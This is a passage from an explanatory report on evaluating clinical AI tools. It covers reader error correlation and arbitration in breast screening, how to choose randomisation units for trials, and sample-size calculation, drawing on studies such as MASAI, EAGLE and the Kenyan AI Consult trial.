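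*Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment in cancer diagnosis, measured shared errors and found fewer with AI. Without AI, individuals were right 67.8% of the time, and a majority vote raised this to 70.5%. With AI during the task, individuals were right 75.5% of the time, and a majority vote raised this to 82.6%. Voting added 7.1 points with AI and 2.7 without it, although both votes were less accurate than they would have been if people's errors were independent. Perhaps the tool corrected mistakes that many people were making, and the remaining errors varied more from person to person.

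A shared tool can raise or lower the correlation between clinicians' errors, depending on whether it fails on the same patients as they do and how much they rely on it. A hospital can't tell which will happen from the tool's accuracy.

Delaying an AI tool's output can limit its influence on clinicians' initial judgments. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a systematic review, lists showing the AI's marks to both radiologists during their readings as one of three common ways to add AI to double reading. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* instead hid the output from both radiologists until a consensus meeting and added the AI's highest-risk cases to the agenda. The tool therefore could not influence the first two readings.

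### When the second reader sees the first opinion

Colleagues can also pass errors to each other. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* randomized, for each mammogram, whether the second reader got marks from the AI or from a radiologist, and whether that reader knew the source.

| First reader | Second reader caught the cancer | Second reader missed it |
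| --- | --- | --- |
| Caught the cancer | 303 | 13 |
| Missed the cancer | 20 | 32 |

Second readers missed 4% of the cancers the first reader caught and 62% of those the first reader missed, which gives a correlation of about 0.6 between their errors. If the errors were independent, both readers would have missed about 6 of the same cancers instead of 32. Some of the correlation must come from cancers that are hard for anyone to see, and some may come from anchoring, the tendency to stick too closely to the first opinion one hears. The study can't separate these two causes because every second reader had the first reader's marks.

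The second readers dismissed 13 correctly detected tumours, all of them found by the AI. In six of these cases, the second reader did not know the marks came from AI, so prejudice against the tool is unlikely to explain those dismissals. The researchers suggest that the tumours were subtle or the boxes around them were imprecise.

Second readers were also better at correcting the AI's errors than those of a human first reader. After accounting for whether the first reading was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when that reading came from the AI. Most of this advantage came from rejecting false alarms. Some of the AI's false alarms were harmless calcium deposits, which may be easier to dismiss than a colleague's mistakes. The advantage did not make up for the AI's larger number of false alarms, and final accuracy was 80.8% when the AI read first and 85.0%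 when a human did.

### The NHS arbitration study

Warren and colleagues' study is the best available test of a complete workflow with arbitration. It used stored mammograms, most from 2016, from 50,000 women at two London screening centres. The researchers excluded about 9% of the women, nearly all because the tool could not process their mammograms, which left 45,602. Google made the tool and employs several of the researchers, though the study was publicly funded.

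For every woman, the human arm used the original decisions of both readers, and the AI arm replaced the second reader's decision with the tool's. Centre 1 arbitrates only disagreements, while centre 2 arbitrates whenever either reader wants a recall. The two arms together produced 8,732 cases for arbitration, and 22 accredited readers, working in pairs, made a new decision on each.

| | Two human readers | Human and AI | Difference |
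| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final sensitivity | 48.0% | 49.2% | +1.2 points (−0.7 to 3.2) |
| Final specificity | 96.5% | 96.8% | +0.3 points (0.0 to 0.6) |
| Arbitrations, centre 1 | 891 | 2,158 | +142% |
| Arbitrations, centre 2 | 2,558 | 3,125 | +22% |

The AI arm recalled about 9 more of the 723 women with cancer than the human arm did, and about 135 fewer healthy women. It met the study's main test, which was that neither sensitivity nor specificity could be more than 5 percentage points worse. That margin is much too generous for specificity, because a 5-point loss would have added about 2,240 healthy women to the roughly 1,570 recalled in the human arm. Warren and colleagues accept that future studies should consider a different margin for each measure.

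Arbitrations rose much more at centre 1 because centre 2 was already sending every recall to a panel. At both centres, the second reader could see the first reader's opinion, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026). The tool had no access to that opinion and so could not be influenced to agree with it, which may also have increased arbitrations.

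The AI arm needed half as many ordinary readings. Warren and colleagues estimated the saving in reading time at 36% for centre 1 and 44% for centre 2, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. Applying that assumption to their published counts gives about 33% and 34%. Women whose mammograms the tool can't process would still need two human readers, which reduces the saving further.

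### Where the extra cancers went

Before arbitration, the tool seemed to offer a much larger gain. The next table shows what happened to the women at each step of the workflow, with counts calculated from the paper's percentages. Interval cancers are diagnosed between screens, and next-round cancers are found at the following screen, three years later.

| | Flagged by either human | Recalled after arbitration | Flagged by human or AI | Recalled after arbitration |
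| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found at the original screen (352) | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Interval cancers (136) | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| Next-round cancers (235) | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |
| All cancers (723) | 403 | 347 | 473 | 356 |
| Healthy women (44,879) | about 3,900 | about 1,570 | about 5,300 | about 1,440 |

The AI arm detected 70 more cancers than the human arm before arbitration and 9 more after it. Its sensitivity for interval cancers fell from 32.4% to 8.8%. Another 250 cancers never reached arbitration because neither the first reader nor the tool flagged them.

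In the AI arm, the panels recalled 93% of the flagged women whose cancers were found at the original screen. But they recalled only 25% of the flagged women with interval or next-round cancers, about the same as the 27% of flagged women without cancer. Recall rates for the last two groups were also similar in the human arm, at 41% and 40%.

This makes simple distrust of AI a less convincing explanation. The panels were less willing to recall women in the AI arm, but this applied to healthy women too, and they could not tell these cancers from normal tissue in either arm. If they had just trusted the tool more, they would have recalled more women with cancer and more healthy women.

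### The 93 overruled cancers

The panels lost 117 cancers in the AI arm. The tool had recommended recall for 93 of them, and only the first reader had done so for the other 24. The 93 consisted of 13 cancers found at the original screen, 28 interval cancers and 52 next-round cancers.

A correct recommendation did not always mean that the tool had found the cancer. Warren and colleagues knew the cancer's location for 84 of the 93 women.

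| What the tool marked | Women |
| --- | --- |
| The cancer and nothing else | 24 |
| The cancer, plus other areas | 20 |
| One of several cancers | 4 |
| Only the wrong place | 36 |

In 36 cases, then, the panel was right to reject the mark it was shown. If the panel had recalled those women, the assessment clinic might have examined the wrong area and sent them home. The tool correctly marked at least one cancer in the other 48 cases (57%), but in 20 of those the panel also saw false marks. The tool did not display a confidence level for each box.

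Earlier mammograms probably mattered as well. The panel had them for 75% of the 93 women, compared with about half of all women whose cases went to arbitration. The tool does not use them. A radiologist who sees that a suspicious area has not changed in three years has a sensible reason to dismiss it, even though such areas sometimes turn out to be cancer.

The panels also correctly overruled the tool on 2,307 healthy women, about 25 for each cancer they dismissed. If all those AI flags had led to recalls, the hospital would have recalled about 25 healthy women for each extra woman with cancer, compared with about 4 in the AI arm as it was run. The ratio would be closer to 50 if we counted only cancers that the tool is known to have marked correctly. Some screening programmes might accept this to find cancers that would otherwise grow for another year or more, but it is a large number of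 healthy women to recall.

In Google's own account of the study, *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, Xi and Golden (2026) describe the cancers that the tool flagged but panels overruled as a downside, and call for more work on trust and on explaining the tool's output. Explanations will help if they help panels distinguish correct flags from false ones, but those that only make the tool more persuasive would mostly add false alarms.

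Swedish panels also seemed to discount the tool. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, they recalled 4.6% of women flagged only by AI and 14.2% of those flagged by a single radiologist. Yet among the women recalled, 22% of those flagged by AI had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those flagged by a radiologist. The difference in cancer rates may exaggerate the panels' mistake, because they probably chose the most convincing of the AI's flags.

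### What the NHS design can and cannot show

The first readers made their decisions years earlier, when they expected a human colleague to read the same mammogram. A first reader who knows the second reader is a machine might take more care or leave the difficult cases to the machine. Warren and colleagues could not observe either reaction.

The arbitrators worked outside normal hours, and their decisions could not affect any patient. Only one of the 22 had used AI before. They could tell which cases came from the AI arm, as they would in a real clinic. For about a quarter of the women at centre 1 and 7.5% at centre 2, the copied paperwork gave the human reader's opinion without showing where the suspicious area was. Leaving these women out did not change the main result.

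The original readers also helped create the reference standard. Of the 723 cancers, 352 are counted because those readers found them, so the human arm automatically gets all of these right. If only the tool could see a cancer, and the cancer grew too slowly to be found within 39 months, the tool's correct flag may count as a false alarm. This biases the comparison against the tool, though the tool benefits from recalls being counted as successes even when the mark was in the wrong place.

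Warren and colleagues had new panels arbitrate the human arm as well, instead of using the original outcomes. This was a good choice because any effect of taking part in a study should then apply to both arms. It also shows how much panels vary. The new panels dismissed 26 of the 352 cancers that the clinics had found from the same mammograms, nearly three times the 9-cancer difference between the arms.

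The study provides very little evidence on whether some pairs of arbitrators work better with AI than others. Working patterns determined the pairs, which kept changing. If readers paired only with colleagues from their own centre, there were 36 possible pairs at centre 1 and 78 at centre 2. The 8,732 arbitrations included 584 cancers, so if these had been spread equally across all 114 pairs, each pair would have judged about five cancers, split between the two arms.

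Grouping the arbitrations by pair does not fully account for clustering, because a strict reader may belong to a dozen pairs and the analysis treats those pairs as unrelated. The published intervals may therefore be somewhat too narrow. To compare pairs properly, a study would have to assign both partners and cases at random and use a model with a separate effect for each reader.

### Simulated panels and real ones

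Real arbitration is expensive to study, so researchers often simulate it from old records. Sharma, Ng and colleagues did this with 275,900 screening cases from Britain and Hungary in *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (2023). When an AI tool's decision differed from the first reader's, they used the original arbitration decision if there was one, and otherwise the original second reader's decision, which in those cases always matched the first reader's.

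When the AI flags a cancer that both original readers had passed, the simulation has no arbitration decision to use. It uses the second reader's "no recall" instead, so it dismisses every such flag. The tool can add a cancer only if the first reader had wanted to recall the woman and the original panel overruled that reader. Unsurprisingly, the simulated workflow detected fewer cancers than the original one, 8.6 per 1,000 women instead of 8.8 at the British sites. Sharma and colleagues could show that a tool does little harm under these assumptions, but they had almost no way to detect a benefit.

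Other shortcuts overstate a tool's benefit. Kelly and colleagues report that Google's tool raised cancer detection by 17.7% or 20.2%, depending on the arbitration rule, but they counted cancers before arbitration. In the NHS arbitration study, counting before arbitration gives a rise of 17%, which fell to 2.6% after real panels arbitrated.

A simulation could also assume that panels judge the AI's flags as accurately as they judge human ones. In the human arm, the panels kept 93% of the cancers found at the original screen. Applying that rate to the 124 interval and next-round cancers flagged in the AI arm gives about 115 recalls, but the real panels recalled 31. Past accuracy is a poor guide here because the cancers that AI adds are harder to judge than the ones panels normally see.

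Simulation is still useful for estimating how many extra arbitrations a tool will cause, because that depends only on the first two readings and the centre's rule. To estimate the tool's effect on the final decision, a hospital needs people to arbitrate real disagreements. It can save money by simulating first and then giving panels a random sample of the cases whose route the tool would change.

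### What to record at every handover

A hospital that stores only the final decision can't tell at which step in the workflow a patient was missed. It should record the following each time a person or the tool passes a case to someone else.

| Record | What it is for |
| --- | --- |
| Each person's decision, and the place they marked, before they see any other opinion | Calculating individual miss rates and the correlation between them |
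| What each person then saw, and in what order | Separating the influence of the tool from that of a colleague |
| The decision after seeing it, with the names of everyone involved | Finding out who changes their mind and whether pairs differ |
| The rule that sent the case on or closed it | Counting the patients who never reach arbitration |
| The reason for overruling a flag | Distinguishing a mark in the wrong place from a correct one that nobody believed |
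| The patient's eventual diagnosis | Checking whether each decision was right |

Warren and colleagues recorded most of this, including who sat in each pair, which areas the pair marked and whether earlier images had changed their decision. But the pairs saw the first reader's opinion and the AI's marks together, before giving any decision of their own, so it is impossible to know whether a pair that recalled a woman had already noticed the cancer or needed the tool to point it out. Having each pair enter a one-click provisional decision before the marks appear would answer this, although committing to an answer may make people less willing to change it.

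Independent first decisions are not standard practice. *Breast screening reporting and arbitration* (Hackney, Szczepura and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 49 British screening units and found that they organised reading and arbitration in different ways. It recommends that second readers work without seeing the first opinion, because this shows each reader's own performance most clearly.

The same records can be used to test an alert that passes from a nurse to a physician. The hospital should log each alert that the nurse decides not to pass on, with the reason, and find out what happened to the patient. It should also follow up at least a random sample of the patients for whom no alert fired, because a patient missed by both the tool and the staff will not appear in any handover record.

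## Choosing whom to randomise

Handover records show where patients drop out of a workflow, but finding out whether the tool changes what happens to patients requires a comparison group. If a trial randomises who gets the tool, any other differences between the two arms should be due to chance. Evaluators can randomise patients, clinicians, whole teams or sites, clinic days, or the dates when sites start using the tool. Their choice affects how many patients the trial needs and which questions it can answer.

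### Contamination and clustering

Contamination is exposure of the comparison group to the tool or to what clinicians learn from it. A radiologist who sees AI marks on half of the scans may start to look harder at the same places on the other half. If a share c of the comparison patients get the tool's full benefit this way, the measured effect is only (1 − c) times the true effect, and the trial needs 1/(1 − c)² times as many patients to detect it. With 20% contamination, a true gain of 5 points is measured as 4, and the trial needs 1.56 times as many patients.

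Randomising whole groups reduces contamination but makes clustering more costly. The design effect, the factor by which clustering raises the number of patients needed, is:

1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of patients in each cluster, and ICC is the intraclass correlation, the share of total outcome variance that lies between clusters. Clusters of 8 patients with an ICC of 0.15 give a design effect of 2.05. Contamination of 30% increases the required sample size by about the same factor (1/0.7² = 2.04), so randomising patients would need a smaller trial if the evaluators expect less than 30% contamination.

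Contamination also biases the result, usually by making the arms look more alike, whereas clustering makes it less precise. In a trial meant to show that a tool is no worse than current practice, this bias can hide real harm, and enrolling more patients doesn't remove it.

| Unit | Contamination risk | Cost in patients | Can show | Cannot show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | High if clinicians learn from the tool | Lowest | Effect of a different route through one team | How the team performs once every patient gets the tool |
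| Clinicians | Moderate, through colleagues and shared patients | Higher, and needs many clinicians | Average effect, and differences between groups such as juniors and seniors | Which individuals gain |
| Teams or sites | Low if staff stay put | Often highest | Effect on the whole workflow, including handovers | Which members gain |
| Clinic days | High for lasting habits and unfinished work | Moderate to high | Quick effects on queues and decisions | Slow changes in skill |
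| Start dates | Low before the switch, unless staff move between sites | High with few sites | Effect of introducing the tool | Effect free of assumptions about changes over time |

### Patients in a shared team

The Swedish MASAI trial randomised 105,934 women who came for breast screening in 2021 and 2022. In the control arm, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other arm, an AI tool assigned each mammogram to single or double reading and marked suspicious areas. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. The table also includes the detection rates from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review.

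| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 (1.23 to 1.92) | 1.76 (1.42 to 2.15) |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18). The upper limit was narrowly below 1.20, as the trial's preset non-inferiority margin of 20% required. That margin is equivalent to about 0.35 extra interval cancers per 1,000 women.

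This is good evidence that the workflow as a whole, in this screening programme, does not raise interval cancers by more than a fifth. The workflow also reduced the work of reading mammograms by 44.2%. The trial does not establish that the tool reduces interval cancers, because the arms differed by only about 11 women, out of 53,000 in each. Stephen Duffy, an emeritus professor of cancer screening who was not involved in the trial, made this point in Canadian Healthcare Technology's *AI helps doctors spot breast cancer in scans* (2026). He also wanted further follow-up to see whether the control group "catches up."

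That follow-up matters for interpreting the sensitivity figures. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and the interval cancers, which gives 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%, in the AI arm. If the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76, sensitivity would have been 78.4%, so about two thirds of the gain comes from finding more cancers at screening and the rest from having fewer interval cancers. If later screens find a matching number of additional cancers in the control group, the tool found its extra cancers early, but if they don't, some of those extra cancers might never have harmed anyone.

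A clear advantage of randomising women within a shared team was that the same radiologists' strengths and weaknesses affected both arms. But the result applies to the team as a whole and is weak evidence about any one radiologist. Some may have missed more cancers with the tool while their colleagues, or the tool's sorting, made up for it. The two arms together had only about 175 interval cancers, so if ten radiologists had shared them equally, each would have had about 17 to compare across both arms.

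Even with many more cancers, comparing a radiologist's misses between the two arms would be awkward. The tool changed which mammograms got a second reader, so the misses would come from different kinds of reading. The trial also cannot separate the benefit of sorting the mammograms from the benefit of marking them.

Partial contamination is also possible. A woman in the control arm could not accidentally get the tool's sorting, but her radiologists could have learned from its marks on other women's images or come to rely on them. Radiologists' skills could therefore change in a programme that uses the tool for everyone, in ways this design would miss.

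### Clinicians

If the tool mainly affects how a clinician thinks, it is often better to randomise clinicians. *AI-driven early detection of severe influenza in Jiangsu, China* describes such a design. Half of the clinicians will be randomly assigned to use an AI model and half to work without it, with separate randomisation by hospital level and by seniority (resident, attending or chief). This keeps the arms balanced and lets the evaluators estimate the average gain at each level. The Kenyan trial mentioned earlier also randomised clinicians, and its sample size is a useful worked example.

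Randomising clinicians works best when one clinician handles each patient. Suppose a trial gives the tool to half of its clinicians, and two clinicians, paired at random, contribute to every decision. A quarter of patients will have two assisted clinicians, a quarter will have none, and half will have one. Only half of the patients clearly belong to either arm. Pairing assisted clinicians only with each other would solve this, but it would change who works with whom, which may itself affect the decision.

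More patients per clinician can't make up for too few clinicians, just as more cases can't make up for too few readers in a reader study. With six clinicians in each arm, one unusually good diagnostician can shift an arm's result no matter how many patients that person sees.

### Why such a trial cannot show who benefits

Trials that put each clinician in only one arm never observe the same clinician both with and without the tool, so they cannot distinguish a tool that helps every clinician from one that helps some and harms others. Suppose three unaided clinicians have accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, and three similar clinicians with the tool have 65%, 75% and 85%. The average gain is 5 points. The tool may raise every clinician's accuracy by 5 points. But the trial would produce the same numbers if the tool raised one clinician from 60% to 85% and another from 70% to 75%, and lowered a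 third from 80% to 65%.

A larger trial would leave the same ambiguity. Suppose it shows precisely that clinicians' true accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 points in both arms and that the tool raises average accuracy by 2 points. The standard deviation of the individual effects could still be anywhere from 0, if the tool leaves every clinician's rank unchanged, to 10, if it reverses the ranking. If the effects are normally distributed, the tool could make anywhere from none to 42% of clinicians less accurate.

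Reporting results separately by seniority can show that juniors gain more on average than seniors, but not which juniors do worse with the tool. Trials that randomise whole teams have the same limitation, because each team member works in only one arm.

There are two ways to observe each clinician both with and without the tool. In a crossover trial, clinicians or sites switch between the two conditions. In a trial with a baseline period, everyone works unaided for a while before half of them get the tool.

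### Carry-over in crossovers and baseline periods

In a crossover trial, the main danger is carry-over, where what happens in one period affects the next. Suppose the tool adds 4 points of accuracy, and clinicians keep 2 of those points after it is switched off because they learned from it. Those who start unaided show a gain of 4, but those who start with the tool show a gain of only 2, so the average is 3. If they instead lose 2 points of unaided skill because they came to depend on the tool, those who start with it show a gain of 6, and the average is 5. Randomising the order cancels the effect of practice, which occurs in both orders, but not carry-over, which occurs only after the tool has been used. A few weeks without the tool may help clinicians forget particular images, but it won't necessarily undo what they have learned.

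*Systematic assessment of the medical utility of radiology and diagnostic Artificial Intelligence* describes a six-month crossover trial of a fracture-detection tool at four British healthcare trusts. Each site alternates between months with and without the tool, starting with one or the other at random. The main outcome includes repeat hospital visits, so timing matters for patients as well as clinicians. If a doctor misses a fracture in a month without the tool, the patient may come back in a month with it, so the evaluators have to count that visit against the month of the original X-ray.

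One way to avoid carry-over from the tool is to have everyone work unaided first. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists each read 100 heart scans unaided, then received training on the AI, then read another 100 with it. Despite the study's title, the assisted readings always came second, so the design could not separate the tool's effect from the effects of practice and training.

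A baseline period followed by randomisation deals with this better. The evaluators estimate the effect on each assisted clinician by taking that clinician's change since baseline and subtracting the average change in the comparison arm. If an assisted clinician improves by 6 points while the comparison clinicians improve by 2 on average, the estimate is +4 points, before any shrinkage to account for chance.

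The comparison arm also shows how much clinicians' results move around without the tool. If the tool's effect is unrelated to how a clinician would have changed anyway, and clinicians in both arms see similar numbers of patients:

Between-practitioner variation = √(variance of changes in the assisted arm − variance of changes in the comparison arm)

If those changes have standard deviations of 5 and 4 points, the between-practitioner variation is √(25 − 16), or 3 points.

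Measuring a baseline can also cause carry-over. Clinicians who know that someone is measuring their accuracy may work more carefully for the rest of the trial, which leaves less room for the tool to help. If they expect to get the tool soon, they may take less care beforehand. And if they already use a similar tool informally, the baseline isn't unaided. Regression to the mean is also a problem, so it is fairest to compare clinicians with those in the comparison arm who had similar baselines, not with the whole arm.

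### Teams and sites

Randomising whole teams keeps colleagues who share patients in the same arm. An early example is the EAGLE trial (*Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction*, 2021). Ejection fraction is the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. A low value is treatable but often goes undiagnosed. The AI checked ordinary electrocardiograms for signs of low ejection fraction, and an ultrasound scan of the heart was needed to confirm the diagnosis.

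The EAGLE trial randomised 120 primary care teams at 45 clinics or hospitals. The 181 clinicians in the assisted arm had access to the AI's results, while the 177 in the other arm gave their usual care. *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction* reports that positive results also triggered an email suggesting a heart scan, and another email if the clinician neither ordered one nor gave a reason for not doing so. The trial therefore tested the AI together with these reminders.

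| | Usual care | With the AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | 11,068 | 11,573 |
| New diagnosis of low ejection fraction within 90 days | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| The same, among patients with a positive AI result | 14.5% | 19.5% |
| Patients who had a heart scan | 18.2% | 19.2% |
| The same, among patients with a positive AI result | 38.1% | 49.6% |

The tool led to about one extra diagnosis for every 200 patients (odds ratio 1.32, 1.01 to 1.61). The reported p-value of 0.007 suggests a lower limit closer to 1.08, so the evidence is probably a little stronger than the interval implies. The total number of scans hardly rose, because the extra scans went mainly to patients with positive results. The outcome was diagnosis, so this result doesn't show whether those patients lived longer or felt better.

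Each team in EAGLE worked in only one arm, so the trial could show that teams with the tool made more diagnoses, but not which of the 181 clinicians made more than they would have without it. The number of diagnoses a clinician makes also depends on which patients come in and whether the clinician acts on the emails.

Even a small intracluster correlation (ICC) matters when clusters are large. *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) uses an ICC of 0.0017 from the trial's report to calculate a design effect of 1.85, treating the 45 clinics as the clusters, with about 503 patients each. The trial actually randomised 120 teams, with about 189 patients each, and the same formula then gives 1.32.

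Randomising teams may not have been necessary. Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, tested a similar tool in Taiwan by randomising 13,631 individual hospital patients. Contamination may be a small problem here, because the AI uses patterns that people can hardly see, so doctors can't easily learn to spot them in other patients. The alerts could still make doctors more inclined to order heart scans in general. When Ahmed and colleagues combined both trials with a smaller one from Nigeria, the AI raised new diagnoses by 36% (12% to 64%), with no detectable disagreement between the trials. That is mildly reassuring, but comparing three trials in very different settings is a weak test of how much contamination occurred.

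Randomising teams is least convincing when there are few of them. With four hospitals, there are only six ways to choose the two that get the tool, so the two best will both get it one time in six.

### Clinic days

Some outcomes, such as waiting time, are shared across a whole clinic. If a tool sends half of the patients home early, the rest wait less, including those in the comparison arm. Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by randomising 105 clinic days at an eye hospital in Bangladesh (*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*). The tool they tested diagnoses diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, without a doctor. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with its manufacturer, Digital Diagnostics.

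On every study day, eligible patients who agreed to take part had the AI examination. On the 54 control days, all of them then saw a specialist. On the 51 intervention days, patients with a negative result went home after the examination, and only those with disease or unclear images saw the specialist. Clinic staff learned which kind of day it was by email just before opening, but the researchers did not tell the specialists which kind it was.

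Completed visits for patients with diabetes rose 40%, from 1.14 to 1.59 per specialist per hour. The planners had assumed 8 patients a day and an ICC of 0.15, so the trial needed about twice as many patients as one with independent outcomes.

This is strong evidence that the clinic could handle more patients, but it provides very little evidence about whether specialists made better diagnoses. By design, the specialists saw more difficult cases on intervention days. Among participants who needed a specialist after the AI examination, the average severity score was 2.80, compared with 1.06 on control days. Comparing the specialists' accuracy between the two kinds of day would therefore mean comparing patients with different severity. Each specialist worked on both kinds of day, which in principle allows individual comparisons, but there were only three specialists.

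The tool's sensitivity was 93.9% compared with a human grader, so it would have missed some patients with disease. As a precaution, patients in the trial with negative results were advised to have another eye examination in three months instead of the usual twelve.

A newer trial shows how easily days can affect each other. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) randomised weekdays at five NHS trusts and analysed 93,326 chest X-rays. Staff could see the AI's marks every day. On intervention days, the tool also alerted them to suspicious X-rays so that they could report those first. The median time to a report was 34 hours with prioritisation and 47 without, but the median time to a CT scan was 53 days in both arms. The time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with prioritisation and 46 without.

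The trial therefore suggests that moving X-rays up the queue does not by itself speed up diagnosis. It can't show whether the AI's marks help, because both arms had them. Many X-rays also waited more than a day for a report, so an urgent one from an intervention day could overtake one left over from a control day. Part of the 13-hour gain may have come from making control X-rays wait longer. If so, a hospital that used prioritisation every day would gain less. The statistical tests treated the X-rays as independent, even though those from the same day share staff and a queue. The intervals are therefore probably too narrow, and it is slightly more plausible than they suggest that the trial missed a benefit.

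### Start dates

In a stepped-wedge trial, every site starts without the tool, and sites switch to it in random order until all have it. Hospitals often like this design because every site eventually gets a promising tool. The protocol *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* gives this as one reason for using the design in Brazilian cities. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*, plan to use the same design to test an alert on hospital wards.

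Randomising the dates is much better than comparing results before and after adoption. The scoping review *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes a study in which deaths appeared to fall after a hospital introduced a tool. Once the researchers compared this change with the change in a control group, the estimate became too imprecise for them to rule out that the tool had no effect.

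*Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025) reports a stepped-wedge trial in four children's emergency departments over five ten-week periods. The machine-learning tool identified children who were at high risk of septic shock, a dangerous drop in blood flow caused by infection, but did not yet have it. The main outcome was whether a child with suspected sepsis received antibiotics and fluids within an hour.

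With the tool, 39.0% of children received prompt treatment, compared with 38.9% without it. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.07, with an interval from 0.61 to 1.88. The trial found no benefit but could easily have missed one, since the interval runs from a 39% fall in the odds of prompt treatment to an 88% rise. Only 1,331 of the 200,354 visits met the criteria for the analysis.

Another problem is that children were included in the analysis if there was concern about sepsis, and an alert can create that concern. If alerts led staff to suspect sepsis in children who were less ill, the two groups would not be comparable. The assisted group contained 979 of the 1,331 children, though differences in the departments' size or in the season could explain this imbalance. Evaluators should define eligibility by something the tool cannot change, such as symptoms recorded at arrival.

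The main weakness of the design is that assisted patients come later, on average, than unaided ones. If treatment is getting faster by a minute a month anyway, and the average assisted patient arrives six months after the average unaided one, a useless tool will appear to save six minutes. The analysis has to adjust for calendar time and assume that the trend was similar at every site.

An earlier trial at four Houston hospitals shows several of these difficulties. In *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested software that finds blocked brain arteries on scans and alerts the stroke team. They decided against randomising patients because staff in an emergency might not know whether to expect an alert. Among 243 patients, the tool was associated with an 11-minute shorter wait between arrival and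 the start of surgery to remove the clot. Adjusting for calendar time barely changed the estimate.

However, some doctors rotated between hospitals, so they could carry habits from a site with the tool to one without it. The researchers also had the academic hospital start last because it needed more time to prepare. That left only three hospitals to randomise, with six possible orders, so most of the statistical confidence comes from the statistical model rather than the randomisation. Deaths fell from 31% to 13% after the tool arrived. Eleven minutes could hardly explain such a large fall, so the patients or their care probably differed in other ways too.

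### Which unit for which workflow

Evaluators can work through these questions in order and stop at the first that fits.

1. Does the tool change a patient's route without teaching clinicians much that they could use on other patients? Randomise patients. This suits a tool that replaces the second reader or sorts mammograms, as in MASAI.
2. Does one clinician make each decision, after seeing the tool's output? Randomise clinicians if there are enough of them, and measure everyone's unaided performance first.
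3. Does a case pass between people who share patients, as when a nurse relays a sepsis alert to a physician? Randomise the smallest group that seldom exchanges staff or patients with another group, such as a ward or a primary care team, provided there are enough groups.
4. Are there too few groups, or is the outcome about a queue? Randomise days if staff can switch the tool on and off and its effects end quickly. If work often carries over to the next day, randomise weeks or months instead.
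5. Will every site get the tool, with no realistic way to withdraw it? Randomise start dates, with as many sites as possible and a long enough unaided period at each to estimate the trend.

If none of these is practical, the hospital may do better to join a multi-site trial than to run its own. If it mainly wants to know which clinicians should have the tool, it should choose a design that observes each clinician with and without it, or run a reader study alongside the trial with enough cases per clinician to distinguish a real loss from chance.

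## Calculating how many clinicians and patients a trial needs

Before a trial starts, the evaluators must decide how many patients to enrol and how many clinicians to divide them among. The Kenyan trial mentioned earlier shows how this calculation works and how a shared workflow can make it inaccurate.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics run by Penda Health, a private network in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers hold a three-year diploma and usually see patients without a doctor. For 12 weeks in 2025, 52 of the 103 worked with an AI tool and 51 worked without it. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients.

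The tool, AI Consult, used the language model GPT-4o to check what the officer typed into the patient's electronic record. It showed green if it found no problem, yellow for a minor one and red for a critical one. Officers did not have to ask it anything and could ignore its advice.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, unexpectedly needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and two physicians who did not know which trial arm the patient was in judged each reported event. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, gave Penda computing credits and technical advice, and two of the researchers hold Penda stock options.

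### From a target to a number of patients

The planners expected treatment to fail for 2% of patients without the tool. They wanted an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 1% (the trial's power), and accepted a 5% risk of finding a difference when none existed. If patients were independent, the standard formula would be:

Patients per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. The planners then assumed a design effect of 1.5 for clustering and expected to lose 10% of patients before the end of follow-up. The table shows these steps for their target and for a smaller improvement.

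| Step | Fall from 2.0% to 1.0% | Fall from 2.0% to 1.6% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent patients per arm | 2,300 | 17,300 |
| Both arms | 4,600 | 34,700 |
| Multiplied by 1.5 for clustering | 6,900 | 52,000 |
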